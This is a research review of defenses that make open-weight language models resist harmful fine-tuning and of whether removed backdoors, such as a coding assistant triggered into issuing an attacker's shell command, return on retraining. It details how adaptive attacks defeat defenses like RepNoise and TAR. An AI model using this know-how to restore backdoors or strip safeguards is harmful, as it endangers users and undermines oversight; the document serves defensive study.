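$$\lVert\theta_t-\theta^*\rVert^2\le\left(1-\frac1\kappa\right)^t\lVert\theta_0-\theta^*\rVert^2,$$

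where $\theta^*$ is the best possible setting of the weights. After 100 steps, the factor on the right is about 0.00003 for $\kappa=10$ and 0.90 for $\kappa=1000$.

*Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective* (2025) built a defense on this idea for a simple case, in which the attacker trains only a linear classifier on top of a fixed linear feature extractor. The defender looks for features that make the harmful task harder to learn than it would be from the raw input, while keeping other tasks easy to learn.

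But the inequality gives only an upper limit on the remaining distance, and an attacker can do much better. Suppose the loss is $\tfrac12(100u^2+0.01v^2)$, which has a condition number of 10,000, and both weights start at 1. One step with a learning rate of 0.01 takes $u$ to zero and removes 99.99% of the loss. The weight $v$ will take a very long time to reach zero, but that doesn't matter to an attacker whose harmful behaviour depends on $u$.

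BECON, the method that Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) propose in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, therefore also makes the harmful gradient small. Its objective is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{refuse}}+\lambda_1\mathcal{L}_{\text{plateau}}+\lambda_2\min_k\lVert g_k\rVert^2-\lambda_3\max_k\lVert g_k\rVert^2.$$

The plateau term penalizes the drop in harmful loss after one simulated step, much as Booster does, and gives more weight to the examples whose loss changes most. For the last two terms, which concern curvature, BECON splits each harmful batch into parts and computes a gradient $g_k$ for each. The squared lengths of these gradients give bounds on the smallest and largest curvature that take little compute. The last term makes one of the gradients longer, which conflicts with the plateau term, but all three terms together worked best in a test, with the plateau term alone giving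 most of the protection. After Llama-2-7B was trained on mathematics problems with data that were 20% harmful, the share of harmful responses was 23.9% with ordinary safety training, 20.1% with the two curvature terms, 10.4% with the plateau term and 3.7% with all three.

When the attacker used only harmful data, the share of harmful responses with BECON was 1.0% after 5 epochs, 27.5% after 20 and 52.5% after 100. With RepNoise, it was 13.0%, 15.7% and 55.8% at the same points, so BECON was better in short attacks but worse around 20 epochs. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that BECON slows harmful fine-tuning but does not prevent it. The defended model lost 4.6 points on one common-sense benchmark and 3.7 on another, and learned mathematics less well.

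BECON did better at preventing a model from relearning hazardous biology. With BECON, Zephyr-7B-beta answered 64% of the hazardous questions wrongly after relearning on 60 examples, compared with 37% with unlearning alone. Fan and colleagues measured 45% with SAM in a similar test. The two teams may have used different attack settings, but the gap is large enough to justify testing both methods under the same settings.

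SpecDef (spectral deformation) increases the curvature without any training. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, multiply a few of the largest singular values in some layers by a factor $\alpha$ and insert extra layers that cancel the change. For a single weight, this replaces $y=wx$ with

$$y=\frac1\alpha\,(\alpha w)\,x.$$

The output is the same, but the model is far more sensitive to training. With $w=1$ and $\alpha=10{,}000$, the inserted weight is 0.0001, so a training step that adds another 0.0001 doubles the output. The same change to the original weight would change the output by 0.01%. The attacker has to use a very small learning rate to avoid ruining the model, and below a certain rate the model no longer learns from the updates.

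Rosati and colleagues applied SpecDef to a version of Llama-3.1-8B that had unlearned hazardous biology. With $\alpha=10{,}000$, relearning ruined the model within about a dozen steps at every learning rate they tried. Applying SpecDef takes seconds, and even much larger values of $\alpha$ changed benchmark scores by only about a point.

However, moderate values of $\alpha$ can help the attacker. Without a defense, harmful fine-tuning at the lowest learning rate took 293 steps to reach its target. With $\alpha=1000$, runs ended after 33 steps on average with a higher harmfulness score, although at least one of them also ruined the model. The harmful fine-tuning runs all failed only when $\alpha$ was 1 million.

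SpecDef doesn't distinguish harmful from harmless data, so it gives up the model's trainability altogether. Rosati and colleagues also prove that an attacker who understands the method can restore normal training by making the model larger, with overhead that grows linearly with its size. The proof covers a broad class of methods that work by slowing convergence. They recommend such methods against accidents and do not claim these methods would stop a determined attacker.

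### Which activations would a backdoor defense noise?

The defender could adapt RepNoise to the poisoned coding assistant by raising the loss on the attacker's command and turning the activations on triggered questions into noise. But a triggered question is an ordinary programming question with a comment added, and the model has to process it well to answer correctly. If all of its activations became noise, the trigger would still act as a backdoor, producing nonsense instead of the attacker's command. This problem doesn't arise when RepNoise is applied to harmful answers, because nobody needs the model to process those well.

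A narrower approach is to train the model to reduce the change that the trigger causes in each layer's activations towards zero, so that it processes the question as if the comment were not there. Depth was important in the RepNoise experiments, which suggests doing this at every layer. Suppose one weight $a$ detects the trigger, another weight $b$ turns the detection into the attacker's command, and the backdoor works when $ab$ is above 0.5. The attacker minimizes $\tfrac12(1-ab)^2$ with a learning rate of 0.1. If the defender sets $a$ to 0 but leaves $b$ at 1, the backdoor returns in 6 steps. If the defender sets both weights to 0.01, it takes 48 steps, because each weight's gradient is proportional to the other weight.

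But a real assistant needs both parts for other purposes, because it has to notice comments in code and write shell commands. A clean model can do both and lacks only the link between them, which probably helps to explain why Fu and Gao's base model learned the backdoor so quickly. The defense would have to weaken abilities that users want in order to slow relearning the way the two small weights do.

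If the trigger is unknown, the defender also has to guess which change to suppress. A planted trigger like the one Iwahana and colleagues used might serve as a stand-in. But switching from one set of harmful questions to another broke RepNoise, and an unknown trigger could differ from its stand-in by more than that. The defender could instead noise the activations on the attacker's command, which requires knowing the behaviour but not the trigger. But ordinary installation guides also contain commands that download and run a script, and the assistant might lose the ability to write those.

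SpecDef needs no guesswork because it blocks training on all data. That could suit a purified model that people will use without fine-tuning, but not the company that wants to train the coding assistant on its own programming questions.

### A backdoor looks like an ordinary instruction

Suppose the company teaches the assistant to add its standard licence text whenever a file ends with a certain comment. Like the backdoor, this rule makes the model give a fixed response to a short piece of text. The two differ in what the response does and who wanted it, but the gradient doesn't contain that information. A defense that generalized to all triggers and responses would therefore also stop the model from learning the licence rule, while a defense limited to one trigger and one command would allow the rule but give no protection against other triggers.

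Limiting the defense to a dangerous class of responses, whatever the trigger, is a reasonable compromise. It might stop the assistant from learning to run scripts from unknown servers while still letting it learn the licence rule. But whether it works would depend on how clearly the model separates dangerous commands from similar legitimate ones.

Hazardous knowledge is easier to protect from relearning than a backdoor, because a model without it has a lot to learn. Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned a model whose developers had filtered hazardous biology out of its original training data. At the highest learning rate, it took about 126 steps to answer 60% of the biology questions correctly, compared with 10 steps for the ordinary Llama-3.1-8B. At a third of that rate, the filtered model had reached only 47.6% after 510 steps, whereas Llama passed 60% after 20. The two models differ in more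 than their data, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that removing knowledge completely can make it considerably harder to relearn, even without immunization. The coding assistant's backdoor, however, was easy to teach even to a base model that had never seen it.

Self-destruction has one advantage against someone who wants to restore a backdoor, because a backdoor works only if other people keep using the model. A person who fine-tunes a model for harmful answers might accept some loss of quality, but damage that made users suspicious would defeat a backdoor attack.

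However, the clean examples in a retuning attack could prevent that damage. In the main test by Min and colleagues, 5 of 1,000 images carried the BadNet trigger. If SEAM made the triggered and clean gradients exactly opposed, the triggered gradient would outweigh the clean one only if it were more than 199 times as long. This can happen because a model that already does well on clean examples has very small gradients on them. But the clean gradient would grow as the model got worse, and training might settle where the two balance, with neither a working backdoor nor a collapse.

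A downstream user whose fine-tuning data still contains poisoned examples would probably be better off with a broken model than with a hidden backdoor, since a broken model is easy to notice. But the coding assistant's trigger looks like an ordinary debugging comment. If the defense also reacted to similar comments in harmless code, fine-tuning on ordinary programming questions could damage the model, and the user would have no way of knowing why.

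## How fast do purified language models relearn their backdoors?

Only a few teams have retrained a purified language model to see whether its backdoor returns. Fu and Gao designed two methods to delay or prevent the backdoor's return, but both edit the weights rather than train the model to resist relearning. Most of the methods below find the directions in a model's weights that carry the trigger's effect and delete them. Some of these edits take less than a minute, so slower training for durability is only worthwhile if it makes the backdoor harder to relearn than these edits do.

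Fu and Gao's subspace projection deletes one direction from each part of a poisoned adapter. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* describes OrthoPurify, which compares the backdoored model's weight changes with those of a briefly trained clean model and deletes the directions found only in the backdoored model. *Removing the Needle in the Haystack* (Kim, Lampos and Drayson, 2026) describes NEEDLE, which deletes the direction that separates triggered from normal responses while protecting the directions the model uses to refuse harmful requests.

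Two other methods involve training. *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference* (Li and Kim, 2026) presents BD-VAX, which plants various backdoors in copies of the suspicious model, suppresses the components that change in all of them, and repairs the model with light fine-tuning. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi, 2026) presents TICU, which trains a model to respond to an input the same way with and without the trigger.

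| Method | Model | Backdoor | Relearning budget | Clean control | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subspace projection | Qwen2.5-0.5B with LoRA | Attacker's shell command | 5 poisoned examples, 1 to 3 epochs | Base model and benign adapter | 100% ASR after one epoch, controls at 0% |
| OrthoPurify | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Fixed phrase in image captions | 10 to 500 poisoned samples | None | Slower return than after pruning |
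| NEEDLE | Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-4B | Insult, refusal or inserted API key | No test in the main experiments | – | – |
| BD-VAX | Chat and code models of 7 to 13 billion parameters | Insult, refusal or inserted code | Durability is not a stated goal | – | – |
| TICU | Text classifiers of 66 million to 7 billion parameters | Wrong label | Not among the measures named | – | – |

### What one deleted direction leaves behind

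To find the direction to delete, Fu and Gao ran 12 questions through the poisoned coding assistant, alone and with each of six suffixes. If $u$ is the direction in which the resulting changes to the adapter's output vary most, the edit replaces $B$ with

$$B' = (I-uu^\top)B.$$

After the edit, the adapter can no longer write along $u$, but it can still write in its other directions. The trigger kept 58.3% of its effect, measured as the norm of the output changes. That was too little to produce the attacker's command, so the attack success rate (ASR) was zero.

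The deleted direction is not specific to the backdoor. Polite suffixes such as "thank you" gave nearly the same direction as the real trigger, and deleting that direction also brought the ASR to zero. This happens because $B$ amplifies some directions more than others, so almost any change to the question appears mainly along the direction that $B$ amplifies most. When Fu and Gao applied the edit to a clean adapter that had learned to give short answers, the average answer grew from 56 to 119 characters, compared with 141 for the base model.

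As noted at the start, this assistant's purified adapter is back at 100% after one epoch of retraining, while the base model takes two epochs and the benign adapter three. The training loss already differs in the first epoch, averaging 0.399 for the purified adapter, 2.270 for the base model and 3.020 for the benign adapter. If these are averages per token, as is usual, they correspond to typical probabilities of about 67%, 10% and 5% for each token of the attacker's answer.

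Backdoors that produce something other than shell commands also return quickly. With a backdoor that produces a phishing message in Chinese, the purified adapter reached 100% after one epoch and the base model 25%. Purified adapters for Qwen models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters also returned to 100% after one epoch. Most of these figures come from 12 questions and a single run. In a larger test with 50 questions and three runs, an adapter with three triggers returned to 100% every time, while the base model stayed at 0% after the first epoch.

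Other edits did little better. After one epoch, the ASR was between 91.7% and 100% for versions of Fine-Pruning and ANP, deletion of the adapter's largest components, and an earlier projection method that edits both ends of the weight matrix. Rounding the purified $B$ to two bits per number destroys most of its detail, but the ASR was still 91.7% after one epoch.

However, the retraining data contain no clean examples, so a model could reach 100% by answering every question with the attacker's command. Fu and Gao do not report how often the retrained models give the command without the trigger. Another of their backdoors was meant to respond only when two clauses appeared together. It worked 25% of the time before purification, but its ASR was 100% after purification and one epoch of retraining, so the model had evidently learned something easier than the original backdoor. The comparison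 with the base model still shows that purification left something useful to the attacker, but this may be partly familiarity with the command, not only a link between trigger and command.

### Why the purified adapter has a head start

Fu and Gao attribute what happens in the first epoch to what remains of the trigger's effect. To test this, they deleted directions from both $A$ and $B$ over six rounds, each time choosing one at right angles to the earlier ones. They then retrained each version on the five poisoned examples.

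| Rounds | Trigger's effect remaining (%) | ASR after 1 epoch (%) | ASR after 2 epochs (%) | First-epoch loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58.3 | 100 | 100 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 36.6 | 100 | 100 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 28.4 | 75.0 | 100 | 1.24 |
| 4 | 22.7 | 41.7 | 100 | 1.56 |
| 5 | 16.9 | 8.3 | 100 | 1.77 |
| 6 | 12.4 | 0 | 100 | 1.98 |

All six versions had an attack success rate of zero before retraining, so the usual test of a purification method would not have distinguished them. The head start in relearning the backdoor disappears only when about an eighth of the trigger's effect is left.

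Each round also shrinks the whole adapter, which could be the real cause, but two further experiments provide evidence against this. Adding random noise to the poisoned adapter more than doubled its size but left the trigger's effect in place, and the ASR was still 100% after one epoch. Randomly rotating the columns of the poisoned $B$ kept its size but scrambled its directions, and the adapter then relearned like the base model. The direction of the remaining weights therefore matters more than their size, much as Chen and colleagues found for unlearned text.

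The paper also gives a second explanation, based on the gradient. Deleting a direction from $B$ leaves $A$ untouched, so $A$ can still detect the trigger. If $z$ is the layer's input and $g$ the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output, then

$$\nabla_{B'}L=\beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[g\,(Az)^\top\big].$$

This gradient generally has a component along the deleted direction $u$, so the first training step starts to restore that direction. Fu and Gao found such a component in all 168 adapted parts of the network. On average, it made up 3.47% of the gradient's squared length, about 31 times the share expected for a random direction.

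This explains less than the remaining effect does. In the main retraining experiments, Fu and Gao merge the adapter into the weights before attaching a new one, so $A$ no longer exists as a separate matrix. The poisoned adapter with $B$ set to zero still had its $A$ but relearned like the base model, so they conclude that the merged remainder determines how the model relearns in this setting. The gradient measurement also lacks a clean comparison. A benign adapter might show a similar component when learning the same command, simply because that direction is useful for changing the answer.

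Deleting more directions cannot help in the second epoch, because by then even the base model learns the backdoor. The benign adapter does better because of what it has learned. When Fu and Gao randomly rotated the adapter's $B$ matrix, preserving its size and singular values, the ASR after two epochs rose from 41.7% to 100%. Presumably the clean examples had made the adapter more confident in normal answers to technical questions, and retraining had to overcome that confidence first.

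### Borrowing resistance from a clean adapter

Fu and Gao used these findings to design two methods. Dual-subspace erasure (DSE) deletes six of the adapter's eight directions from both $A$ and $B$ in a single pass. DSE-BA does the same, then fills the six empty places with the largest components of a clean reference adapter. The table gives the results for 50 questions and three runs.

| Model before retraining | ASR after 1 epoch (%) | ASR after 2 epochs (%) |
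|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0 | 100 |
| DSE | 0 | 100 |
| Adapter trained on 100 clean examples | 6.7 | 76.0 |
| DSE-BA with a reference trained on 100 examples | 5.3 | 81.3 |
| Adapter trained on 1,000 clean examples | 0 | 42.0 |
| DSE-BA with a reference trained on 1,000 examples | 1.3 | 43.3 |

The DSE model relearns the backdoor about as fast as the base model, and the DSE-BA model about as fast as its clean reference. On this test, both methods therefore remove the backdoor, but neither immunizes the model against relearning it. The abstract's 25% ASR for DSE-BA after two epochs comes from a smaller test and represents three of 12 questions. In that test, the ASR was 100% after the third epoch.

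DSE-BA resembles its reference because most of the finished adapter comes from that reference. The retained and borrowed parts write to orthogonal directions, so their squared norms add. The retained part has a norm of 1.28 and the finished adapter has a norm of 9.89, so the original adapter contributes less than 2% of the squared norm. A defender who already has the reference could use it alone and get the same durability. DSE-BA is worth using only if the small retained part contains something valuable, which the tests do not establish.

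The method also works less well on some other backdoors. After two epochs, DSE-BA's ASR was 50% when the trigger was natural business phrases or an inserted clause, and 100% when it was a sentence structure or a pair of clauses. Fu and Gao list no clean control for these triggers, so it is unclear whether DSE-BA failed to remove them or clean models learn them just as fast. On InternLM2.5-1.8B, DSE did not delay relearning past the first epoch, although the loss in that epoch was ten times higher than after the single projection.

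Training an adapter on 1,000 clean examples took about nine minutes on a laptop graphics card. A practical target for a durability objective on this task is therefore to keep the ASR below 42% after two epochs of the same attack, or to delay the backdoor's full return beyond the third epoch. An objective such as path-aware minimization could beat subspace projection by a wide margin and still be no better than training a new adapter on clean data.

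### OrthoPurify and the missing control

OrthoPurify's appendix contains the relearning test described earlier, with 10 to 500 poisoned samples, in which the backdoor returned more slowly after OrthoPurify than after pruning. Fu and Gao incorrectly write that OrthoPurify's evaluation covers only the ASR right after purification.

OrthoPurify has a more precise way than subspace projection to decide what to delete. The defender fine-tunes the original, publicly available weights on 64 clean samples for a few steps. For each weight matrix, the method then takes the ten largest directions of this clean update and the ten largest of the backdoored update, and measures the angles between the two sets. In the experiments, most angles were below 30 degrees, but a few were above 70. OrthoPurify deletes every direction with an angle above 50 degrees:

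$$W_{\text{pur}}=W_0-(W_0-W_{\text{pre}})DD^\top,$$

where $W_{\text{pre}}$ stands for the original weights, $W_0$ for the backdoored ones, and the columns of $D$ are the directions to delete. This brought the ASR to 0% in all 24 main tests, which covered six attacks, two models and two tasks. At most 17% of the squared weight change along the suspicious directions remained, whereas the other defenses left at least 93%.

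The relearning test used two of the attacks, BadNet and TrojVLM. BadNet replaces an image's caption with "you have been hacked lol", and TrojVLM inserts the same phrase into an otherwise normal caption. The results appear as curves, without percentages in the accompanying text. The comparison also favours OrthoPurify, because the defenses had not weakened the backdoors equally before retraining began. CLP, one of the two pruning methods, had left BadNet at 59.8% and TrojVLM at 50.6%. Fine-Pruning is the better comparison because it had reduced them to 0.6% and 3.7%.

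*Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* concludes that the attacker has to rebuild the backdoor from scratch. Confirming this would require retraining a clean model in the same way as a control, and the researchers already had clean models they could have used. The results at the largest doses are also weak evidence about what purification left behind. The original attack used about 300 poisoned samples (10% of 3,000), so 500 should be enough to teach the backdoor to a clean model too.

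The backdoor returns more slowly after OrthoPurify, which is consistent with Fu and Gao's results. Both experiments suggest that deleting more of the backdoor's effect delays relearning. But they used different models, attacks and training data, so their results cannot be used to rank the methods.

### Methods tested only for removal

Kim and colleagues assume that the defender knows the trigger. Averaged over six backdoors, NEEDLE lowered the attack success rate (ASR) from 99.5% to 1.7% on Gemma-3-4B and from 99.1% to 5.0% on Qwen3-4B, and general ability fell by less than 1%. Besides the ASR, their main measures are accidental triggering, ability, safety and changes in the model's normal output. None of these measures requires training the model further.

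Fu and Gao did retrain a version of NEEDLE, which started at an ASR of 58.3% and reached 100% after one epoch. But their version is not the same edit. It protects the main direction of the clean adapter's output, and where the backdoor overlaps with that direction, it leaves the overlap in place. If $b$ is the backdoor direction and the columns of $R$ are the protected refusal directions, the original NEEDLE computes

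$$W'=W-\frac{u\,(b^\top W)}{\lVert u\rVert^2},\qquad u=(I-RR^\top)b.$$

Since $b^\top u=\lVert u\rVert^2$, the edited matrix satisfies $b^\top W'=0$, so it writes nothing along $b$ even if $b$ overlaps with the refusal directions. The incomplete removal in Fu and Gao's test therefore comes from their adaptation. A model purified with NEEDLE might still relearn its backdoor quickly, since NEEDLE deletes only one direction per layer, but we can't tell from their test.

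Kim and colleagues compared NEEDLE with exact purification, in which they fine-tuned the backdoored models on general instructions with the real trigger and normal answers. Exact purification lowered the ASR to 1% or less for the insult and refusal backdoors, but left it between 84% and 91.5% for the backdoor that inserts an API key into code. The training data probably contained too few coding questions for the model to learn that the trigger should have no effect on them. NEEDLE lowered the ASR for this backdoor to 0%, but the comparison is uneven because NEEDLE had estimated the direction from coding questions. A relearning test on a language model can use exact purification as its benchmark only if the purification data resemble the inputs on which the backdoor works.

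BD-VAX needs no knowledge of the trigger and plants backdoors only in copies of the model, unlike the defense that plants a backdoor and then removes it. Its stated goals are to break the link between trigger and behaviour and to preserve normal ability. Kim and colleagues found that it left average ASRs of 37.6% on Gemma and 27.8% on Qwen, so removal was incomplete even before any relearning.

The experiments that led to BD-VAX suggest how a model with a low ASR might still contain much of its backdoor. Li and Kim took a poisoned Llama-2-7B-Chat and undid the poisoned changes in some of its layers. Undoing them in the attention parts, which move information between words, did not stop the backdoor. Undoing them in the MLP parts, which process each position separately, stopped it only when done across at least 12 consecutive layers. A purification method could therefore disable just enough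 of these layers to stop the backdoor and leave the rest for retraining to build on. Fu and Gao's Spark-X2.6-4B adapter is a similar case on a smaller scale. Its backdoor was spread over all eight of the adapter's directions, and deleting one lowered the ASR only from 17.5% to 16.2%.

Chapagain and colleagues designed TICU to avoid a different kind of incomplete removal. Some methods train a classifier to make the attacker's label less likely on triggered inputs. Each training step raises the probabilities of the other labels in proportion to their current values, so the trigger may start to produce the second most likely label. For example, a trigger that used to make the model label every news story "Sports" might now make it label every story "Business". The attack success rate for "Sports" would be zero, but the model would still respond to the trigger, and an attacker would only have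 to change the label back.

TICU instead minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}}+\lambda_1\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}}+\lambda_2\mathcal{L}_{\text{rep}}+\lambda_3\lVert W-W_0\rVert^2.$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on clean text. The second penalizes differences in predicted probabilities between the clean and triggered versions of an input, and the third penalizes differences in their internal representations. Chapagain and colleagues highlight improved accuracy on triggered inputs and fewer predictions changed by the trigger.

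The last term keeps the weights close to the backdoored model to protect clean accuracy. The methods that Siddiqui and colleagues found most resistant to relearning instead push the weights away from their original values. If this distance also matters for text classifiers, the term could make the backdoor easier to relearn. Retraining two TICU models, one with $\lambda_3=0$, alongside a clean control would be a simple test.

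## Do the defenses hold when the attacker changes or prolongs the attack?

Most defenses against harmful fine-tuning fail when the attacker changes the attack or trains for longer. The evidence comes from language models trained to refuse harmful requests or to forget hazardous knowledge, so it applies only partly to removed backdoors.

The defender has to finish the defense before releasing the weights. The attacker can then examine the released model, choose the data, settings and length of training, and start again from the same weights if a run fails. Zloczower and colleagues argue that a defender therefore cannot win by training for longer, because the attacker sets the budget second. Suppose $H(a(\theta))$ is the amount of unwanted behaviour after an attack $a$ on the released weights $\theta$. For a backdoor, this would be the attack success rate (ASR). If $\mathcal{A}$ contains every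 attack that the attacker can afford, the defender needs weights that achieve a low value of

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{a\in\mathcal{A}}\ H(a(\theta)).$$

A test with one fixed attack $a_0$ measures only $H(a_0(\theta))$, which can be much lower than the maximum that an adaptive attacker searches for.

The search can be cheap. The forum post *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* estimates that 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on fairly small models cost about $200. Its author knew of no rigorous study of how the number of steps needed grows with model size.

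An attacker can also improve the odds by repeating the training run. If one run in five restores the behaviour, a user who trains the model once has a 20% chance of restoring it by accident. An attacker who trains it ten times has an 89% chance of at least one success, and can keep the model that worked.

In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) distinguish the safety problem of protecting the average user from accidents from the security problem of stopping every attacker. A defense can help with the first and fail at the second. They compare an honest claim of durability to the rating of a burglar-resistant safe, which might certify only that the safe withstands an expert with common tools for 15 minutes.

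### Small changes to the same attack

Qi and colleagues tested the public versions of RepNoise, which turns the model's activations on harmful text into noise, and TAR, which trains against simulated attacks. They first repeated the original attacks with the original code. The RepNoise code always used the training examples in the same order, so they shuffled them and ran each attack five times. At two of the three learning rates, the most harmful of the five runs scored almost as high as the undefended model.

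TAR's results varied in the same way. Its developers had reported that two of the attacks recovered no hazardous biology knowledge and that a third raised accuracy on the test questions to about 45%. When Qi and colleagues ran each attack five times, each one raised accuracy above 60% at least once, compared with about 71% for the ordinary Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The figures in the original papers all fell within the range of the new runs, but the defenses did much worse in some of the repetitions.

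The attacks also succeeded more often and more consistently when run with a widely used public library instead of the developers' own programs. The RepNoise program computed the loss on padding (filler that makes all the texts in a batch equally long) as well as on the answers. A flaw like this weakens the attack and makes the defense look stronger. About three quarters of the RepNoise test questions also appeared in the data used to train and attack the model, which makes the original test hard to interpret.

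TAR's resistance may depend largely on training being unstable at the start of an attack. In the original attacks, the gradients were extremely large during the first few steps and the attacker's loss rose sharply. Qi and colleagues suspect that these early updates damaged the model. When the learning rate rose more gradually, most of the jump in loss disappeared, and the attack reliably recovered most of the hazardous knowledge. Instability is weak protection because people who fine-tune models routinely try to make training stable.

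One change to the attack required no training. The first public TAR model scored about 25% on the biology questions in the standard test format, the same as guessing. When Qi and colleagues put the questions in Llama's usual chat format and took the answers from the model's full replies, it scored above 45%. A tester could similarly miss a backdoor that survives purification by measuring the ASR in only one prompt format.

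The last change was to the data. Fine-tuning TAR on general text that its developers had wanted the model to retain brought back much of the hazardous knowledge. For RepNoise, 100 harmless examples restored much of the model's willingness to answer harmful questions, although Qi and colleagues used examples of kinds already known to weaken refusals. They argue that training data without a piece of knowledge cannot restore that knowledge if it is really gone. The argument also works for backdoors. If clean fine-tuning brings a backdoor back, as it did in some of the sleeper-agent runs, purification must have left part of it in place. (The reverse does not hold, since a backdoor can survive in the weights without clean training reviving it.)

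None of these changes made the attacks require much more computation. The new TAR attack on hazardous text needed about as much as the original attack with the same batch size, and the RepNoise attacks with harmless data needed less than the largest original RepNoise attack.

Qi and colleagues also found that TAR had damaged the model more than the original tests showed. The revised model scored 55.0% on MMLU, the general-knowledge test that TAR's developers had used, compared with 65.7% for the ordinary model. But it solved only 4.8% of school mathematics problems instead of 74.4%, and 21.1% of programming problems instead of 54.7%, often because its answers were nonsense. It also answered 18.8% of one set of harmful requests, up from 4.3%. A model this damaged would be a poor starting point for most users, even if its defense were durable.

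### What the developers changed

After the first tests, the TAR developers found many biology texts in the data meant to preserve the model's other abilities, and training on them had partly restored what the model was supposed to forget. The developers removed the texts and released a second model, on which Qi and colleagues ran most of the tests described above. The new model no longer scored higher in the chat format, but it often answered harmless biology questions with garbled text.

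Tamirisa and colleagues also narrowed their claims for TAR. They had claimed that the version Qi and colleagues examined was resistant for up to 5,000 steps, but in their revised paper they claim resistance to only hundreds of steps.

Rosati and colleagues had themselves reported attacks that defeat RepNoise, including one with a higher learning rate that raised the harmfulness score to 0.74. They also found that the results depend heavily on the random seed, the number that determines the random choices in training. At the same learning rate, RepNoise withstood three epochs with one seed but failed after one epoch with another. They left averages over seeds out of their main results because of this sensitivity and acknowledged it as a limitation.

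The seed also affects comparisons between defenses. Nguyen and colleagues found that RepNoise did better than their own method, BECON, after 20 epochs of harmful fine-tuning. When they ran both methods with three seeds, BECON did better with two of the seeds. The table gives the percentage of harmful responses.

| Attack | Method | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 epochs | RepNoise | 15.7 | 44.4 | 36.9 | 32.3 |
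| 20 epochs | BECON | 27.5 | 24.6 | 24.6 | 25.6 |
| Higher learning rate | RepNoise | 9.6 | 46.2 | 42.2 | 32.7 |
| Higher learning rate | BECON | 34.3 | 33.1 | 32.9 | 33.4 |

At the higher learning rate, the two means are almost equal, but an attacker who tried all three seeds and kept the most harmful model would reach 46.2% against RepNoise and 34.3% against BECON. A defense whose results vary widely is therefore worse than its mean suggests. Many of the backdoor results, including most of Fu and Gao's smaller tests and all of Zhu and colleagues' tables, include no measure of this variation.

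### Four ways to anticipate an attacker

Zloczower and colleagues reviewed fifteen defenses and grouped their training objectives into four templates. In the formulas, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}$ is the ordinary loss for refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones well, $\mathcal{L}_h$ is the loss on harmful answers, and $\mathcal{L}_c$ is the loss on harmless tasks.

| Template | Objective | Examples |
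|---|---|---|
| Bounded change | $\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}(\theta+\delta)+\lambda\mathcal{L}_c(\theta)$ | Vaccine, VAA, unlearning with SAM |
| Information removal | $\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}(\theta)-\beta\mathcal{L}_h(\theta)+\alpha R_{\text{purge}}(\theta)$ | RepNoise |
| Simulated attack | $\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}(\theta)+\lambda R(\theta')$ | MLAC, TAR, Booster, CTRAP |
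| Coupling | $\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}(\theta)+\mathcal{L}_{\text{couple}}(\theta)$ | SEAM, SDD |

In the first template, $\Delta$ is the set of changes the defender prepares for, such as all weight changes up to a certain size. In the second, $R_{\text{purge}}$ is low when the activations on harmful text contain little useful structure. In the third, $\theta'$ is the weights after a simulated attack, and $R$ penalizes whatever the defender does not want in them. Depending on $R$, this template can produce a model that keeps refusing, as in TAR, or one that collapses, as in CTRAP. In the fourth, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{couple}}$ trains the model so that progress on harmful data comes with damage elsewhere.

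All four defenses protect the model only against a limited attack. An attacker's training can move the weights outside $\Delta$, rebuild useful activations, run longer than the simulated attack, or undo the coupling. After release, nothing in the weights restores the protection as the attacker weakens it.

Path-aware minimization (PAM) would fit best under the first template, although it prepares the model for only one change, a step of length $\rho$ towards the backdoored weights.

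We can use the templates to explain why protection might end, but not to predict when. TAR's developers simulated 64 attack steps and claim that it resists hundreds, so a defense may hold against longer attacks than the one it was built for, though only an experiment can show how much longer.

### Longer training

Zloczower and colleagues tested six of the fifteen defenses: Vaccine, VAA, Booster, CTRAP, SDD, and Fan and colleagues' combination of SAM and unlearning. VAA, which the earlier tests did not include, trains the model to keep refusing when its weights change slightly, and emphasizes the examples the model handles worst. Zloczower's team applied each defense to four chat models: Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Zephyr-7B-beta.

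They then fine-tuned every defended model, and an undefended copy of each, on 9,000 harmful questions and answers for three epochs, or 3,375 steps. They used three learning rates, which gave 72 runs on defended models. They saved the model at 21 points in each run and measured its harmfulness and capability. Harmfulness was the average usefulness of the model's answers to 1,000 new harmful requests, on a scale from 0 to 1. Capability was average accuracy on four multiple-choice tests. They kept the data and the objective fixed, so a rise in harmfulness during a run cannot come from an attack tailored to the defense.

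Harmfulness rose between release and the end in all 72 runs, by 0.372 on average. On Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, the defenses made practically no difference by the end. The six defended models had final harmfulness scores between 0.515 and 0.527, compared with 0.528 for the undefended model.

The count of 72 out of 72 is less informative than it sounds because it includes any increase, even one as small as 0.022. VAA on Zephyr did not exceed 0.069 at any learning rate. But that model's capability was 0.425 at release, compared with 0.664 for the undefended Zephyr, and fell to 0.378 after the attack at the highest rate, so VAA may have made the model hard to retrain partly by damaging it.

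In other runs, the attack damaged the model. With VAA, Qwen3's harmfulness reached 0.363 and then fell to 0.241, while its capability dropped from 0.455 to 0.255, close to guessing. This could count as a success for the defense, since the attacker ended up with a nearly useless model. CTRAP aims for such a collapse but did not produce one on Zephyr, where harmfulness rose from 0.028 to 0.521 and capability fell only from 0.574 to 0.501. With Vaccine, Llama-2's capability rose during the attack from 0.451 to 0.537, and its harmfulness rose from 0.013 to 0.393.

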